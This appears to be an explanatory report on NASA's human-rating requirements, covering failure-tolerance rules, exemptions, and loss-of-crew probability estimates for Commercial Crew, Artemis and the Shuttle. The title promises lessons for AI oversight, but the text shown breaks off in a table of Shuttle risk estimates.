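# Failure-tolerance rules and loss-of-crew probabilities in NASA human-rating, and what they suggest for AI oversight

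## Human-rating and its two kinds of safety requirement

Human-rating is NASA's process for certifying that a space system can carry people on a defined mission. NASA applies two kinds of safety requirement. The first is a set of deterministic rules, which a design meets or fails regardless of its calculated risk. The best known is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The second is a limit on the loss-of-crew probability, the calculated chance that a mission, or a phase of it such as launch, will kill or permanently disable crew. People who oversee advanced AI systems are now combining fixed safeguards with uncertain risk estimates in a similar way, and NASA has more years of experience doing so.

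A design can do well on one kind of requirement and badly on the other. Imagine a capsule with ten functions that the crew cannot survive a launch without, and two independent units for each function. If each unit fails on one launch in 20, both units of a pair will fail on one launch in 400, and the ten pairs together will kill the crew on roughly one launch in 40. No single failure does any harm, so the capsule passes the deterministic rule. Its risk is still more than ten times the 1 in 500 that NASA gives, in its public explainer *Human-Rating and NASA-STD-3001*, as the maximum for an ascent or a descent. Now imagine a capsule in which one valve has no backup. The crew die if the valve sticks, but it sticks only once in 10,000 launches and nothing else on board adds much to the danger. That capsule is comfortably inside the limit and it breaks the rule. (These are made-up numbers, and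 real units often fail for shared reasons, which makes the arithmetic harder.)

NASA makes both kinds of requirement mandatory. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023), the standard that covers the engineering side of the process, requires a space system to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event and, separately, to meet probabilistic criteria with a stated degree of certainty. NASA also warns against relying too heavily on either. Calculated probabilities depend on assumptions, and NASA writes that they are "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe". Backups add weight and complexity, and too many can make the whole vehicle less safe. The standard requires failure tolerance even when a system meets its probabilistic criteria, but NASA has written exemptions into the failure-tolerance rule and grants waivers from it, so a fair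 assessment of the rule has to include how NASA has used them.

### Basic terms

Human-rating covers more than these two kinds of requirement. NASA describes a human-rated system as one that accommodates human needs, uses human capabilities effectively, controls hazards with enough certainty for people to fly, and can bring the crew back safely from dangerous situations as far as is practical. Its standard therefore also has requirements for breathable air and for the crew's ability to take manual control. Older documents use the term "man-rating" for much the same idea. In a 1988 review quoted on NASA's page about applying human-rating, A. Bond described man-rating as both a set of design features and an evaluation process that runs through a whole program.

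The failure rule guards against a slightly different outcome from the one the probability measures. NASA defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or permanently disables a crew member or passenger, or that destroys a major element of the crewed system in a way that could do so. A rocket explosion during ascent is therefore a catastrophic event even if the capsule gets clear and everyone survives. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), NASA's rulebook for missions beyond low Earth orbit, defines loss of crew as death or permanently debilitating injury to one or more crew members. An explosion that the crew escapes unharmed is not a loss of crew. One death in a crew of four counts the same as four deaths, so a loss-of-crew probability does not measure how many people an accident would kill.

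Failure tolerance is the ability to keep a capability after a stated number of failures. The usual way to achieve it is redundancy, which means having more than one way of doing the same job. Although engineers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, a redundant design is not always failure-tolerant. Two identical computers are redundant, but if one software error stops both, the design has not tolerated that error. NASA also counts arrangements other than duplicate units as failure tolerance, such as a backup that works differently from the primary, or cross-strapping, where equipment in one chain can take over for its counterpart in a parallel chain.

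Sources use both "failure tolerance" and "fault tolerance", nearly always for the same rule, so for most purposes a reader can treat them as synonyms. NASA does define the two words differently. A failure is the inability of a part or system to perform its required function within specified limits. A fault is an undesired state of the system, such as a misalignment or a software anomaly, which may or may not cause a failure. The distinction has some practical use, because NASA requires a spacecraft to detect faults in critical systems and alert the crew, so that they learn of a problem before something stops working, while the tolerance rule counts failures. But usage varies even within the agency. NASA writes "fault tolerance" in its public explainer, Bayt defines "failure tolerance" in the glossary but uses "fault tolerance" in the guidance, and NASA (2025), in slides on propulsion standards,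 shortens the rule to "1-FT", which could stand for either.

Engineers estimate the loss-of-crew probability with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines accident sequences and failure rates into an overall probability and its uncertainty. They usually write the result as 1 in N. NASA compares it with a safety threshold, the minimum tolerable level of safety for a given mission. NASA also has a safety goal, a long-term target for missions it flies repeatedly.

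An abort is the forced early return of the crew, in the craft they would have landed in anyway, when the mission cannot safely continue. (NASA calls it "escape" when people have to get out of that craft because it has itself become dangerous.) The ability to abort is a separate deterministic requirement. NASA requires it from the launch pad until the vehicle reaches orbit, and in other forms in Earth orbit and on the way to the Moon, even if the estimated probability of losing the crew is low.

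### The documents

Two agency-wide documents contain these requirements. The older one is NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), an internal directive that engineers usually cite as NPR 8705.2C (NPR stands for NASA Procedural Requirements). It specifies which systems need certification, who is responsible for compliance, and how a program asks for relief from a requirement.

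Until 2023 the third chapter of the NPR also contained the technical requirements, including the failure rule. NASA then moved them into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, because its rules for directives exclude technical requirements. It approved the standard on 12 December 2023, though the public copy still has draft wording on its cover. According to NASA, the move changed none of the requirements. Older citations of chapter 3 of the NPR and newer citations of the standard therefore usually refer to the same text. NASA's technical experts submitted many comments, which the agency deferred to a later revision that would fit the standard to its lunar plans and to commercial partnerships. Agency directives and federal regulations take precedence over the standard where they conflict with it.

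NASA does not appear to have replaced either document by late 2026. The technical standard is still at its first version in NASA's *8000* series list of standards. An early copy of the NPR, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), carries an expiry date of 10 July 2022. Two later NASA lists of directives give the date as 10 July 2024 and 10 July 2025, so NASA has extended the document more than once, but it is unclear whether it has formally done so again. In its software engineering handbook, NASA treats the NPR and the standard as a pair that together give the complete picture.

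Neither document is detailed enough to build a spacecraft from, and NASA describes the technical requirements as a high-level framework that does not cover everything. Program managers translate them into program requirements, specifications and contract clauses. Technical Authorities can add further requirements. They are engineering, safety and health officials who oversee a program from outside its chain of command, with their own funding and authority that comes from the head of the agency. Standards for particular kinds of hardware sit beneath the program documents. One example is NASA's *Standard for the Control of Catastrophic Hazards in Human-Rated Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* (2026), a 221-page document that covers only propulsion. The Johnson Space Center first issued it in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

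### The programs

Most of the cases come from four programs. The Space Shuttle was NASA's partly reusable crewed spaceplane, which flew from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews, in 1986 and 2003. Constellation was NASA's plan in the 2000s to return astronauts to the Moon with new rockets and a capsule called Orion. The US government cancelled it in 2010. Under Commercial Crew, NASA buys flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX and Boeing, private companies that design and own their vehicles. Artemis is NASA's current program to return people to the Moon, using Orion, a large rocket called the Space Launch System, and landers from private companies.

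The human-rating rules apply to the two current programs on different grounds. When NASA began to plan Commercial Crew, its policy required human-rating only for systems it developed itself. A separate policy required it to analyze the risk before putting its people in vehicles it did not control. According to its certification plan for the program, NASA therefore chose to model the commercial certification on NPR 8705.2. The resulting certificate applies only to NASA's missions. The details are in five documents that NASA numbers in an 1100 series. The Behind the Black blog post *‘Human-rating’ document hits the Web with new name* relays a report that each document runs to hundreds of pages.

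In the Artemis program, the NPR covers Orion, the Space Launch System and their ground systems. Landers, surface habitats and other deep-space systems fall under the rulebook in Bayt, which is modeled on the NPR but has its own version of the failure rule. NASA does not require a certificate under the NPR for the International Space Station or Russia's Soyuz spacecraft, and relies on older policies for both.

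NASA buys a growing share of its vehicles, and this has drawn criticism of how it supervises the purchased ones. In a February 2026 report, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel urged the agency to rethink its commercial acquisition strategies and strengthen oversight, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

### The certification decision

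For systems under the NPR, the NASA Administrator, who heads the agency, must grant the certificate before a program's first crewed flight. Technical disagreements about relief from the NPR also go to the Administrator if lower-level officials can't settle them. For the deep-space systems in Bayt, the Associate Administrator grants certification instead.

The certificate authorizes a program manager to operate a system within prescribed limits for defined reference missions, which are standard mission profiles that represent the actual flights. It covers everything physically attached to the crew's vehicle while they are aboard, so a rocket that launches a crewed capsule is part of the crewed system during ascent. If an uncrewed rocket launches a propulsion module that later docks with a crewed spacecraft, the certificate covers the module but not the rocket. At the launch pad, it covers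 only the systems that interact with the crewed vehicle.

So no vehicle is human-rated in general. Bayt describes human-rating as a certification of the design, separate from the flight-readiness certificate that NASA issues before each mission, when it checks that the hardware on the pad matches the certified design and will fly within its limits. The design must be certified again if it changes substantially, if NASA substantially changes how it operates the vehicle, or if construction, testing or flight reveals a gap in the earlier certification that raises the risk enough.

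Evidence on the deterministic rules and on the loss-of-crew probability goes into the same file. For deep-space systems, Bayt lists 23 items that a program prepares over five reviews, from the first review of requirements to the last review before operations. The list begins with a summary of every waiver, deviation and exception the program has requested, along with its exemptions from the failure-tolerance requirement. Later items include the program's loss-of-crew requirements and a summary of its safety analyses. That summary must name the largest contributors to the risk, state the level of failure tolerance in the design, and give specific reasons for any phase of powered or otherwise dynamic flight in which the crew would have no dissimilar backup or abort.

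A vehicle can therefore be certified without meeting every requirement. Bayt lists four functions of certification: checking that the requirements are right, checking that the design complies with them, taking account of past flight experience, and accepting the remaining risk, including risk from waivers and non-compliances. In the NPR, NASA similarly limits the meaning of human-rating to "carefully managed missions where safety risks are evaluated and determined to be acceptable".

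## What the failure-tolerance rule requires

NASA's technical standard requires "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic events". Each program must use its design and safety analyses together to decide whether a function should tolerate more than one failure, and whether the backup should be a copy of the primary or work differently. The Technical Authorities must agree with the result. The standard has no formula for deciding when one backup is too few, so everything above the minimum depends on engineering judgment.

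NASA applies the rule to the system as a whole, which includes automation and software according to its software handbook, and not to each part. A valve with no duplicate is acceptable if other equipment can do its job in time. Backups can still fail together if they share wiring. In the standard's example, two dissimilar backups get their power through the same conduit, so cutting it disables both. NASA also recommends, but does not require, that a system's performance degrade predictably, so that there is time to notice a problem and recover.

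Ending a mission early can count as tolerating a failure if the crew return using the spacecraft's normal systems. Emergency equipment, such as fire extinguishers, breathing masks and launch abort systems, does not count, because it is used after a dangerous event has begun and may not contain it. NASA is not entirely consistent about which equipment counts. It gives pressure suits worn during reentry, which protect the crew if the cabin loses pressure, as an example of dissimilar redundancy, but its next requirement lists launch and entry pressure suits among the emergency equipment that does not count. A program that wanted to rely on suits would presumably have to ask the safety Technical Authority, who is responsible for clarifying the standard.

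### The two exemptions

NASA has written two exemptions into the rule. The first covers structural failure of the primary structure, pressure vessel walls, and pressurized lines, since a spacecraft can't realistically carry a spare hull. It applies only if the program controls the danger through a defined process, using approved standards and margins that make up for the lack of a backup. The exemption covers a split in the wall of a propellant tank, but not a leaking valve on the same tank, which is still subject to the ordinary rule.

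The second exemption is much broader. It covers any other potentially catastrophic hazard that a program cannot control using failure tolerance. The same condition about standards and margins applies, but the Technical Authorities and the Director of the Johnson Space Center, where NASA's astronauts train, must also concur. The Director accepts the risk to the crew.

In the second exemption, "cannot" seems in practice to mean something closer to "cannot sensibly", so how strict the exemption is depends on the officials who approve it. For some of NASA's examples, such as radiation, orbital debris and the shape of the surfaces that face the heat of reentry, a second unit would be of little use. But NASA also tells programs to consider mass, volume, schedule and cost when choosing where to apply failure tolerance, and it allows engineers to argue that a "single string" design, meaning one with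 no backup, is sufficient. In the deep-space rulebook, Bayt tells reviewers to ask why an exemption is needed, what benefit it offers, and what failure tolerance would do to the design. Reviewers can also ask for alternative designs and a comparison of the risk with and without failure tolerance.

An exempt item complies with the failure-tolerance rule, so it does not need a waiver from that rule. NASA says one purpose of the exemptions is to avoid processing waivers for many hazards where redundancy was never the right approach. Bayt adds that an exempt item must still meet every other design requirement, and that a program needs a waiver for any it misses. A spacecraft can therefore comply with the single-failure rule and still have parts whose failure would kill the crew. Counting those parts requires checking the exemptions as well as the waivers.

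### What replaces redundancy

Engineers often call the alternative "design for minimum risk" (DFMR). If nothing can take over from a part, they have to make the part very unlikely to fail. *Lessons Learned and Gaps in Standards Related to Controlling Catastrophic Hazards* (Hurlbert and Albright, 2025), a set of slides for industry on spacecraft propulsion, uses DFMR for the exceptions to failure tolerance.

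NASA lists measures for every stage of a part's life. Designers can use larger safety factors. Manufacturers can put special controls on the production process and make sure everyone who handles the part knows how important it is. Test engineers can age parts artificially, or use one part, the "fleet leader", more than the others so that it shows wear first. Government inspectors can check the part at mandatory points. Programs that rely on analysis instead of a test can check the analysis against tests of hardware that represents the real configuration.

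Bayt expects structures and pressure vessels under the first exemption to keep their full normal margins, such as a safety factor of 1.4 and four times the required life. (A part with a safety factor of 1.4 should withstand 1.4 times the greatest load engineers expect.) Hurlbert and Albright list many more requirements from the Johnson Space Center's propulsion standard. Propellant has to stay more than 3°C above its freezing point, on top of the allowances for uncertainty and heater power. Every engine assembly has to pass a test firing before NASA accepts it, and technicians have to check for leaks before, during and after vibration tests.

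The propulsion engineers also limit what can count as design for minimum risk. According to Hurlbert and Albright, insulation and tape do not qualify, so a spacecraft's thermal control has to tolerate a failure of those materials. They also add a step missing from the agency's rule, in which engineers have to identify which second failure would lead to catastrophe once the first has happened. Engineers do not have to protect against that second failure.

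This approach depends on the quality of the standards behind it. In the current edition of the propulsion standard, NASA acknowledges that programs do not always apply existing standards consistently and that significant gaps remain. Hurlbert and Albright classify the failure-tolerance exceptions as an existing standard that needs clarification or additions. I expect such gaps to matter more for exempt parts than for duplicated ones, because if a poor standard lets a weak valve through, a second valve of a different design may still work, but an exempt part has no backup.

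Reviewers under the deep-space rules use a list of typical questions in Bayt to decide whether the substitute is good enough. They ask how long the crew would be exposed to the hazard and how quickly a failure would take effect. If there is too little time to detect a failure and react, the design has to rely more heavily on margins. They also ask whether the part has flown before, whether any past failures remain unexplained, and whether the program has asked to skip any of the normal tests. Another question is whether the proposed approach would raise or lower the risk of the whole system, according to the probabilistic risk assessment. So although the rule is deterministic, a probabilistic risk estimate can help a program obtain an exemption from it.

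### Operator errors, software and faults

The standard has separate requirements for problems that duplicate hardware does not help much against, such as human error. NASA requires that the system tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophic event, and two or more if the analysis of human error and hazards calls for it. An operator is anyone who commands or interacts with the system during the mission, including flight controllers on the ground.

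The system must also tolerate such an action after any single system failure. So NASA requires protection against one combination of two events, even though the basic rule covers only one failure. After a failure, a design that normally protects against two mistaken actions must still protect against at least one. Hurlbert and Albright describe a case in which a procedural error in the entry sequence caused thrusters to fire while the cabin was repressurizing. The crew were exposed to toxic nitrogen tetroxide, and the pilot lost consciousness.

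The human-rating standard also covers critical software, which is any software, on board or on the ground, whose behavior could lead to a catastrophic event or an abort. Developers must follow strict rules when they write and test it, and according to NASA's software handbook, human-rated software falls under the Class A requirements of the agency's software engineering directive. The system must also be able to limit the damage if the software still behaves dangerously, for example by producing wrong outputs. NASA requires this because it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior" in complex software. The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

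The standard does not specify how to limit the damage, and Bayt goes into more detail. The case that worries him most is a single error, such as an attempt to divide by zero, that stops every computer running the same software. The spacecraft can't then isolate the problem to one faulty computer, and may have to restart some or all of them, which could take longer than the crew have. Bayt gives programs three ways to deal with this:

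- They can provide another way to perform the function, possibly with different software. This is the preferred option, and it satisfies the failure-tolerance rule.
- They can plan to restore the software, if there is enough time to do so before the failure becomes catastrophic.
- They can accept the risk through an exemption, if failure tolerance would be unreasonable or if a phase of flight leaves no time to react. They still need a strategy for recovering the software from any faulty state, and specific reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

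The standard also requires a spacecraft to alert the crew to faults in critical systems, and to be able to isolate and recover from faults that would cause a catastrophic event. If recovery is impossible, isolation alone must prevent the event. NASA acknowledges that no system can detect or isolate every such fault in time, and it does not count this capability as extra failure tolerance. Functions that the crew need to stay alive must also work without communication with Earth.

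### A worked example: loss of attitude control

Attitude control keeps a spacecraft pointing in the right direction. In this invented example, a capsule returning from orbit has to keep its heat shield forward, and the crew will die if it turns too far. The capsule has two sets of steering equipment, A and B, each with its own propellant tank, valves, thrusters and computer. Either set can steer the capsule all the way down. Both computers run the same software, and the power cables for both sets go through one conduit. The crew can switch off either set but would not have time to switch it on again. The results are my reading of how NASA's rules would apply to this capsule.

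| What goes wrong | What still works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A thruster valve in A sticks closed | B | Pass |
| A thruster valve in A sticks open and starts to turn the capsule | B, if the capsule can cut off A's propellant quickly | Pass only if it can |
| Something cuts the shared power conduit | Neither set | Fail |
| Both computers stop because of the same software error | Neither set until a restart | Fail, unless the restart is quick enough or NASA grants an exemption |
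| The wall of A's propellant tank bursts | Possibly B, depending on the damage | Exempt, if the tank meets approved standards and margins |
| A crew member switches off A by mistake | B | Pass |
| B has already failed, and a crew member switches off A by mistake | Neither set | Fail |
| A valve in A and a valve in B stick closed for unrelated reasons | Neither set | Pass, because the rule does not cover two independent failures |

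This capsule fails the rule because of its wiring, its software, and the combination of a failure and a mistake, though a designer who counted only the steering equipment would have said that it tolerates one failure. The designer could fix these problems without adding a third set of thrusters, by running the cables along separate routes, making the software restart quickly enough, and having the capsule reject any command to switch off its last working set. The capsule would then pass, although two unrelated valve failures could still kill everyone on board.

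Alternatively, the designer could add a different kind of backup, such as a ballistic entry, in which the capsule stops steering and falls along a steeper path. This is rougher on the crew and usually lands them well short of the target, but if it needed neither A nor B, it would protect them in every row of the table where neither set works. NASA gives the ballistic mode of Russia's Soyuz capsule as an example of dissimilar redundancy, and recommends a backup for entry where possible. When a system failure put the Soyuz carrying the space station's Expedition 6 crew into a ballistic entry, they landed short, and the recovery forces did not have an accurate location for them. Russia then added a location system, which worked when the same thing happened on Expedition 15.

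However, whether a ballistic mode counts towards failure tolerance depends on which document applies. *Commercial Crew Transportation System Certification Requirements* (NASA 2010), the early certification document for Commercial Crew, lists "ballistic unguided entry capability" as an emergency system. A company could include it when calculating the loss-of-crew probability, but not when showing that its design tolerated failures. Our capsule with the shared conduit would therefore not meet that document's failure-tolerance rule, even with a working ballistic mode, though it would probably meet the rule in the present agency standard.

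### What individual programs require

The deep-space rules in Bayt have the same single-failure minimum and the same two exemptions, with some additions. The largest addition applies to selected exemptions where a program argues that a part is reliable enough to do without a backup. The program has to set a numerical reliability requirement for the part and verify it to an appropriate level of confidence, mostly with real test data. Showing with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in 1,000 uses, by counting successes alone, would take about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. For specific critical failure modes, Bayt also suggests testing parts until they break, which gives engineers information about the margin that a series of successes does not.

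Other additions are smaller. Alarms have to reach the crew anywhere in the living space, and soon enough for them to act. Designers have to try to prevent human errors first, then make them less likely and easier to correct, and finally limit the harm from any that remain. Each program has to write its own guidance on interpreting the failure-tolerance rule, based at least on the notes in Bayt, and include that guidance in its contracts, because a company might otherwise read words like "practical" more generously than NASA does. The deep-space rules are more flexible than the agency standard in one respect. If a hazard develops slowly and the crew have another spacecraft that can return them to Earth, they may not need to be able to control it without help from the ground.

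NASA's 2010 document for Commercial Crew required failure tolerance and left the level, "one, two, or more", to the design and safety analysis. It did not set a single-failure minimum in the same words, but the list starts at one, so the practical minimum was probably the same. For exceptions, the clause on other hazards required only specific approval from the NASA program, whereas the present agency standard requires the Technical Authorities and the Director of the Johnson Space Center to concur. For Commercial Crew, those officials still had to endorse the whole certification package at each major milestone, so they would have had some chance to object.

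NASA required Commercial Crew vehicles to tolerate two failures while operating near the International Space Station and while docked to it, but not during launch, reentry, or the parts of the flight far from the station. Near the station and while docked, the vehicles had to follow the station program's own rules, which the 2010 document traces to section 3.3.11.1 of SSP 50808, a set of requirements for commercial vehicles that connect to the station. Under these rules, no combination of two failures, two operator errors, or one of each may cause a catastrophe. The agency's rules already cover one failure combined with one error, so the station's rules add protection against two failures and against two errors.

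Our imaginary capsule, with its wiring, software and switches fixed, is approaching the station. If a valve in A and a valve in B both stuck closed, it could no longer steer or stop, and it might hit the station. The capsule would therefore not meet the station's rules, unless its course would carry it safely past with neither set working. If the same two failures happened during reentry, a few hours after it left the station, they would kill the crew, but the two-failure requirement would not apply.

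The station program had to approve any variance from this requirement, and companies still had to do their own analysis of how much failure tolerance they needed. In a later revision of the Commercial Crew requirements, CCT-REQ-1130, NASA gave SSP 50808 precedence over the rest of the document during operations with the station. NASA let companies propose alternatives to most of the engineering standards in CCT-REQ-1130, but not to SSP 50808.

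## How a loss-of-crew probability is calculated and judged

NASA engineers calculate a loss-of-crew probability from the probabilities of smaller events that they know more about. Counting accidents would require too many flights. To show with 95% confidence that a mission kills crew less than once in 270 attempts, NASA would have to fly about 800 in a row without a loss. In a 2016 overview, NASA describes its method, probabilistic risk assessment, as answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences could be.

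### Building the estimate

Analysts start with a list of initiating events, such as an engine shutting down or a propellant line starting to leak. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever something can work or fail, such as the abort motor or the sensors that should detect the problem. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome, and a path that ends with dead or permanently disabled crew is an accident sequence. Analysts calculate its probability by multiplying the probability of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

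The branch probabilities often come from fault trees, which work backward from a failure, such as "the abort motor does not fire", to the part failures and human errors that could cause it. If two parts both have to fail, analysts multiply their failure probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when both are rare.

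At the bottom of the trees, analysts need numbers for individual parts and actions. They take these from tests, earlier flights, and similar parts on other vehicles, and use expert judgment where data are lacking. NASA calls the method "inherently and philosophically" Bayesian, meaning that analysts start with a reasonable guess and revise it as evidence arrives. If there is enough flight data on a danger, they can use that data directly. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains that they may calculate only an upper bound for minor dangers, as long as those dangers add little to the total.

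Few of these numbers are known exactly, so analysts give each one a range of possible values and a probability for each value. A computer then typically picks a value for every number, calculates the total risk, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a distribution of possible loss-of-crew probabilities. A wide distribution means that the engineers are uncertain about the risk, not that the risk changes from flight to flight.

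### A worked example

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a rocket and capsule can kill the crew during ascent in only two ways. The limit on the probability of losing the crew during ascent is 1 in 500, or 20 crews in every 10,000 launches.

In the first accident sequence, an engine fails and then the abort fails. Engines fail on 1 launch in 100. The abort fails if both sets of sensors miss the engine failure or if the abort motor does not fire. Each set of sensors misses 1 engine failure in 10, so both miss 1 in 100 if they fail for unrelated reasons. The motor fails 4 times in 100. About 5 aborts in 100 therefore fail, so the sequence kills about 5 crews in 10,000 launches. The engineers have tested all this equipment many times and are confident in the figure.

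The second sequence is a propellant leak that ignites and destroys the vehicle too quickly for an abort. Leaks happen on 50 of every 10,000 launches, but the engineers have little data on how often a leak ignites. They think there is an 80% chance that one leak in ten ignites and a 20% chance that six in ten do.

| Crews lost per 10,000 launches | If few leaks ignite (80% likely) | If most leaks ignite (20% likely) | Mean |
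|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure, then failed abort | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leak that ignites | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The mean risk is 15 crews lost in 10,000 launches, or about 1 in 667, which is within the limit. But there is a 20% chance that the real risk is 35 in 10,000, or about 1 in 286. The 95th percentile, the level that the engineers are at least 95% sure the risk does not exceed, is therefore 35 in 10,000. So this vehicle passes if the limit applies to the mean, but fails if NASA requires 95% certainty that the risk is within the limit.

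The engineers could settle the question by setting fire to some test leaks. They should expect an 80% chance that their estimate will fall to 10 and a 20% chance that it will rise to 35. The tests would not themselves make the vehicle safer, but they would show whether it needs a redesign.

NASA's technical standard leaves open which of these two ways of judging a design to use. It requires a "specified degree of certainty", and each set of probabilistic requirements defines that degree. For crew flights to the International Space Station, according to Dezfuli and colleagues, the Administrator's letter setting out the agency's thresholds and goals specified the mean. The mean takes some account of bad possibilities because they raise it. In the example it is 15, although the most likely figure is 10. But a limit on the mean does not fix the chance that the true risk is over the limit. That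 chance is 20% in the example, and with other numbers it could be 40% even with the mean well below the limit.

### From agency threshold to program requirement

NASA did not always have agency-wide limits. When it moved from prescribing redundancy to letting programs justify their own designs, its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel approved, but worried that each program would also decide for itself what "sufficiently safe" meant. In 2009 the panel recommended that NASA set acceptable risk levels itself, with confidence intervals, and share them with outside organizations that might one day carry NASA's people (reproduced in Groen, 2011, *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy*). It suggested starting from Constellation's existing thresholds. NASA accepted the recommendation and committed to thresholds and goals for human spaceflight, according to a NASA (2013) presentation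 on its risk management.

The relevant NASA Associate Administrator now sets the threshold and goal for each type of mission and gives the reasons for them, and the Administrator approves them. The program derives its probabilistic requirements from these and writes them into contracts if it is buying the vehicle. Dezfuli and colleagues describe the threshold as a criterion for deciding whether to acquire a system. A new vehicle has to meet only the threshold, but the program must then keep improving the vehicle's safety until it meets the stricter goal. The edition of the NPR they discuss does not specify how quickly the program must do this.

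Programs are also supposed to keep reducing risk after they meet the limit. NASA wants a system to be "as safe as reasonably practicable", which means that any further gain in safety would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance. If an inexpensive change would halve the risk of a vehicle that already meets its threshold, the program should make it. Everett (2026), in *An Expected Value Approach to “As Safe as Reasonably Practicable”*, still calls this a fundamental principle at NASA, but notes that it conflicts with standard decision analysis because, under it, safety should not be traded for other goals unless absolutely necessary.

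A program also has to decide which version of the vehicle its estimate describes. Groen distinguishes between the first flight, an operational flight of a proven vehicle, and a mature design in which only uncontrollable risks remain. The estimates for these can differ greatly, and according to Groen, past programs assumed the mature design. The crew of an early flight would therefore face a higher risk than the program's main estimate, even if its calculations were correct.

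### Targets and estimates

For Commercial Crew, the main requirement is a loss-of-crew probability no worse than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission to the space station. The newsletter post *1 in 30 Artemis Greatness and Risk* quotes the clause from NASA's 2010 certification document. The clause applies the limit to the mean of the distribution and also sets limits of 1 in 1,000 each for ascent and entry.

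By the end of 2011 the limits for ascent and entry were 1 in 500 each, so NASA appears to have doubled the risk it would tolerate in each phase while keeping the same limit for the whole mission. Ed Mango, who then managed the program, said in an *Air & Space* interview excerpted by Boing Boing (2011) that NASA set separate limits because it did not want a company to build a very safe ascent and then argue that it needed less protection on the way down. A vehicle that only just met both phase limits would still fail the mission limit, because its risk from ascent and entry alone would be about 1 in 250, before adding any risk from the months in orbit.

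| Mission and scope | Loss-of-crew probability | What the figure is | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Crew, whole 210-day mission | 1 in 270 | Requirement | 2010 onwards |
| Commercial Crew, ascent and entry | 1 in 1,000 each | Requirement | 2010 |
| Commercial Crew, ascent and entry | 1 in 500 each | Requirement | By 2011 |
| Boeing's Starliner | 1 in 270 or better | NASA's finding that Boeing met its contract | August 2019 |
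| SpaceX's Crew Dragon | 1 in 270 or better | NASA's finding that SpaceX met its contract | March 2020 |
| Crew Dragon's first crewed test flight, Demo-2 | 1 in 276 | Estimate given by a NASA spokesman | 2020 |
| Artemis lunar landing, operations at the Moon | 1 in 40 | Threshold | Reported March 2026 |
| Artemis lunar landing, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | Threshold | Reported March 2026 |
| Artemis II, crewed flight around the Moon | None given | NASA declined to give an estimate | March 2026 |

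The two findings on Starliner and Crew Dragon come from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Demo-2's estimate of 1 in 276 met the requirement of 1 in 270 by about 2%, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. The calculation therefore could not establish whether the flight's actual risk met the requirement or narrowly missed it.

The lunar figures come from *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, a March 2026 report by NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* describes them as thresholds for the first two landings, while *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) describes them as the Inspector General's estimates of the risk. The mission's actual risk could be lower or higher than the threshold. If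 1 in 40 is the allowance for operations at the Moon, roughly 1 in 120 is left for the rest of the journey.

Wall also cites a figure of 1 in 200 from the Inspector General for a 210-day Commercial Crew mission, while the contracts specify 1 in 270. The figures differ possibly because NASA's own threshold is looser than the requirement it gave the companies, but Boeing and SpaceX had to meet 1 in 270.

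A landing that just met its threshold would have nine times the loss-of-crew probability of a station mission that just met its requirement. NASA accepts the higher risk partly because the missions are so different. In *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, its release about the report, NASA's Office of Inspector General points out that NASA could not rescue a crew stranded in space or on the lunar surface. The office also finds gaps in NASA's analyses of how a crew would survive an accident.

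NASA gave no risk figure for Artemis II. Wall reports that journalists asked for one repeatedly at a briefing on 12 March 2026, when NASA was aiming to launch on 1 April. Lori Glaze, a senior official for the program, replied, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it." The rocket had flown only once. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II’s Launch Around The Moon* (2026), analysts had assessed individual components, but the officials said they had too little data to assess the whole vehicle realistically. Before the rocket's first, uncrewed flight in 2022, NASA had put the risk to the Orion spacecraft at 1 in 125, as KRDO notes.

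John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, did give a rough range for the chance of mission failure. He said new rockets have failed on about half of their first launches, while a program that flies regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third launch. He placed Artemis II between the two. His range covered missions that don't go as planned, which a crew can survive, so it was not a loss-of-crew estimate. He also doubted the models, in which micrometeoroids and orbital debris are the biggest single risk, even though the last two disasters both began during launch.

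NASA can set a threshold for a harder mission two years later even if it had too little data for an estimate in March 2026, because it can decide how much risk it will tolerate without knowing how much it is taking. However, somebody will eventually have to compare an estimate with the landing threshold, and the rocket will still have flown only a few times.

### The Shuttle's estimates and its record

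The Shuttle is the best test of these methods because it flew 135 times and analysts kept estimating its risk from soon after its first flight until shortly before its last. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, collects most of the estimates. The managers' and engineers' figures come from a news report reposted by collectSPACE.

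| Date | Source of the estimate | Loss-of-crew probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., using engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, using more failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| Early Shuttle years | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Early Shuttle years | Engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house risk assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
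| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
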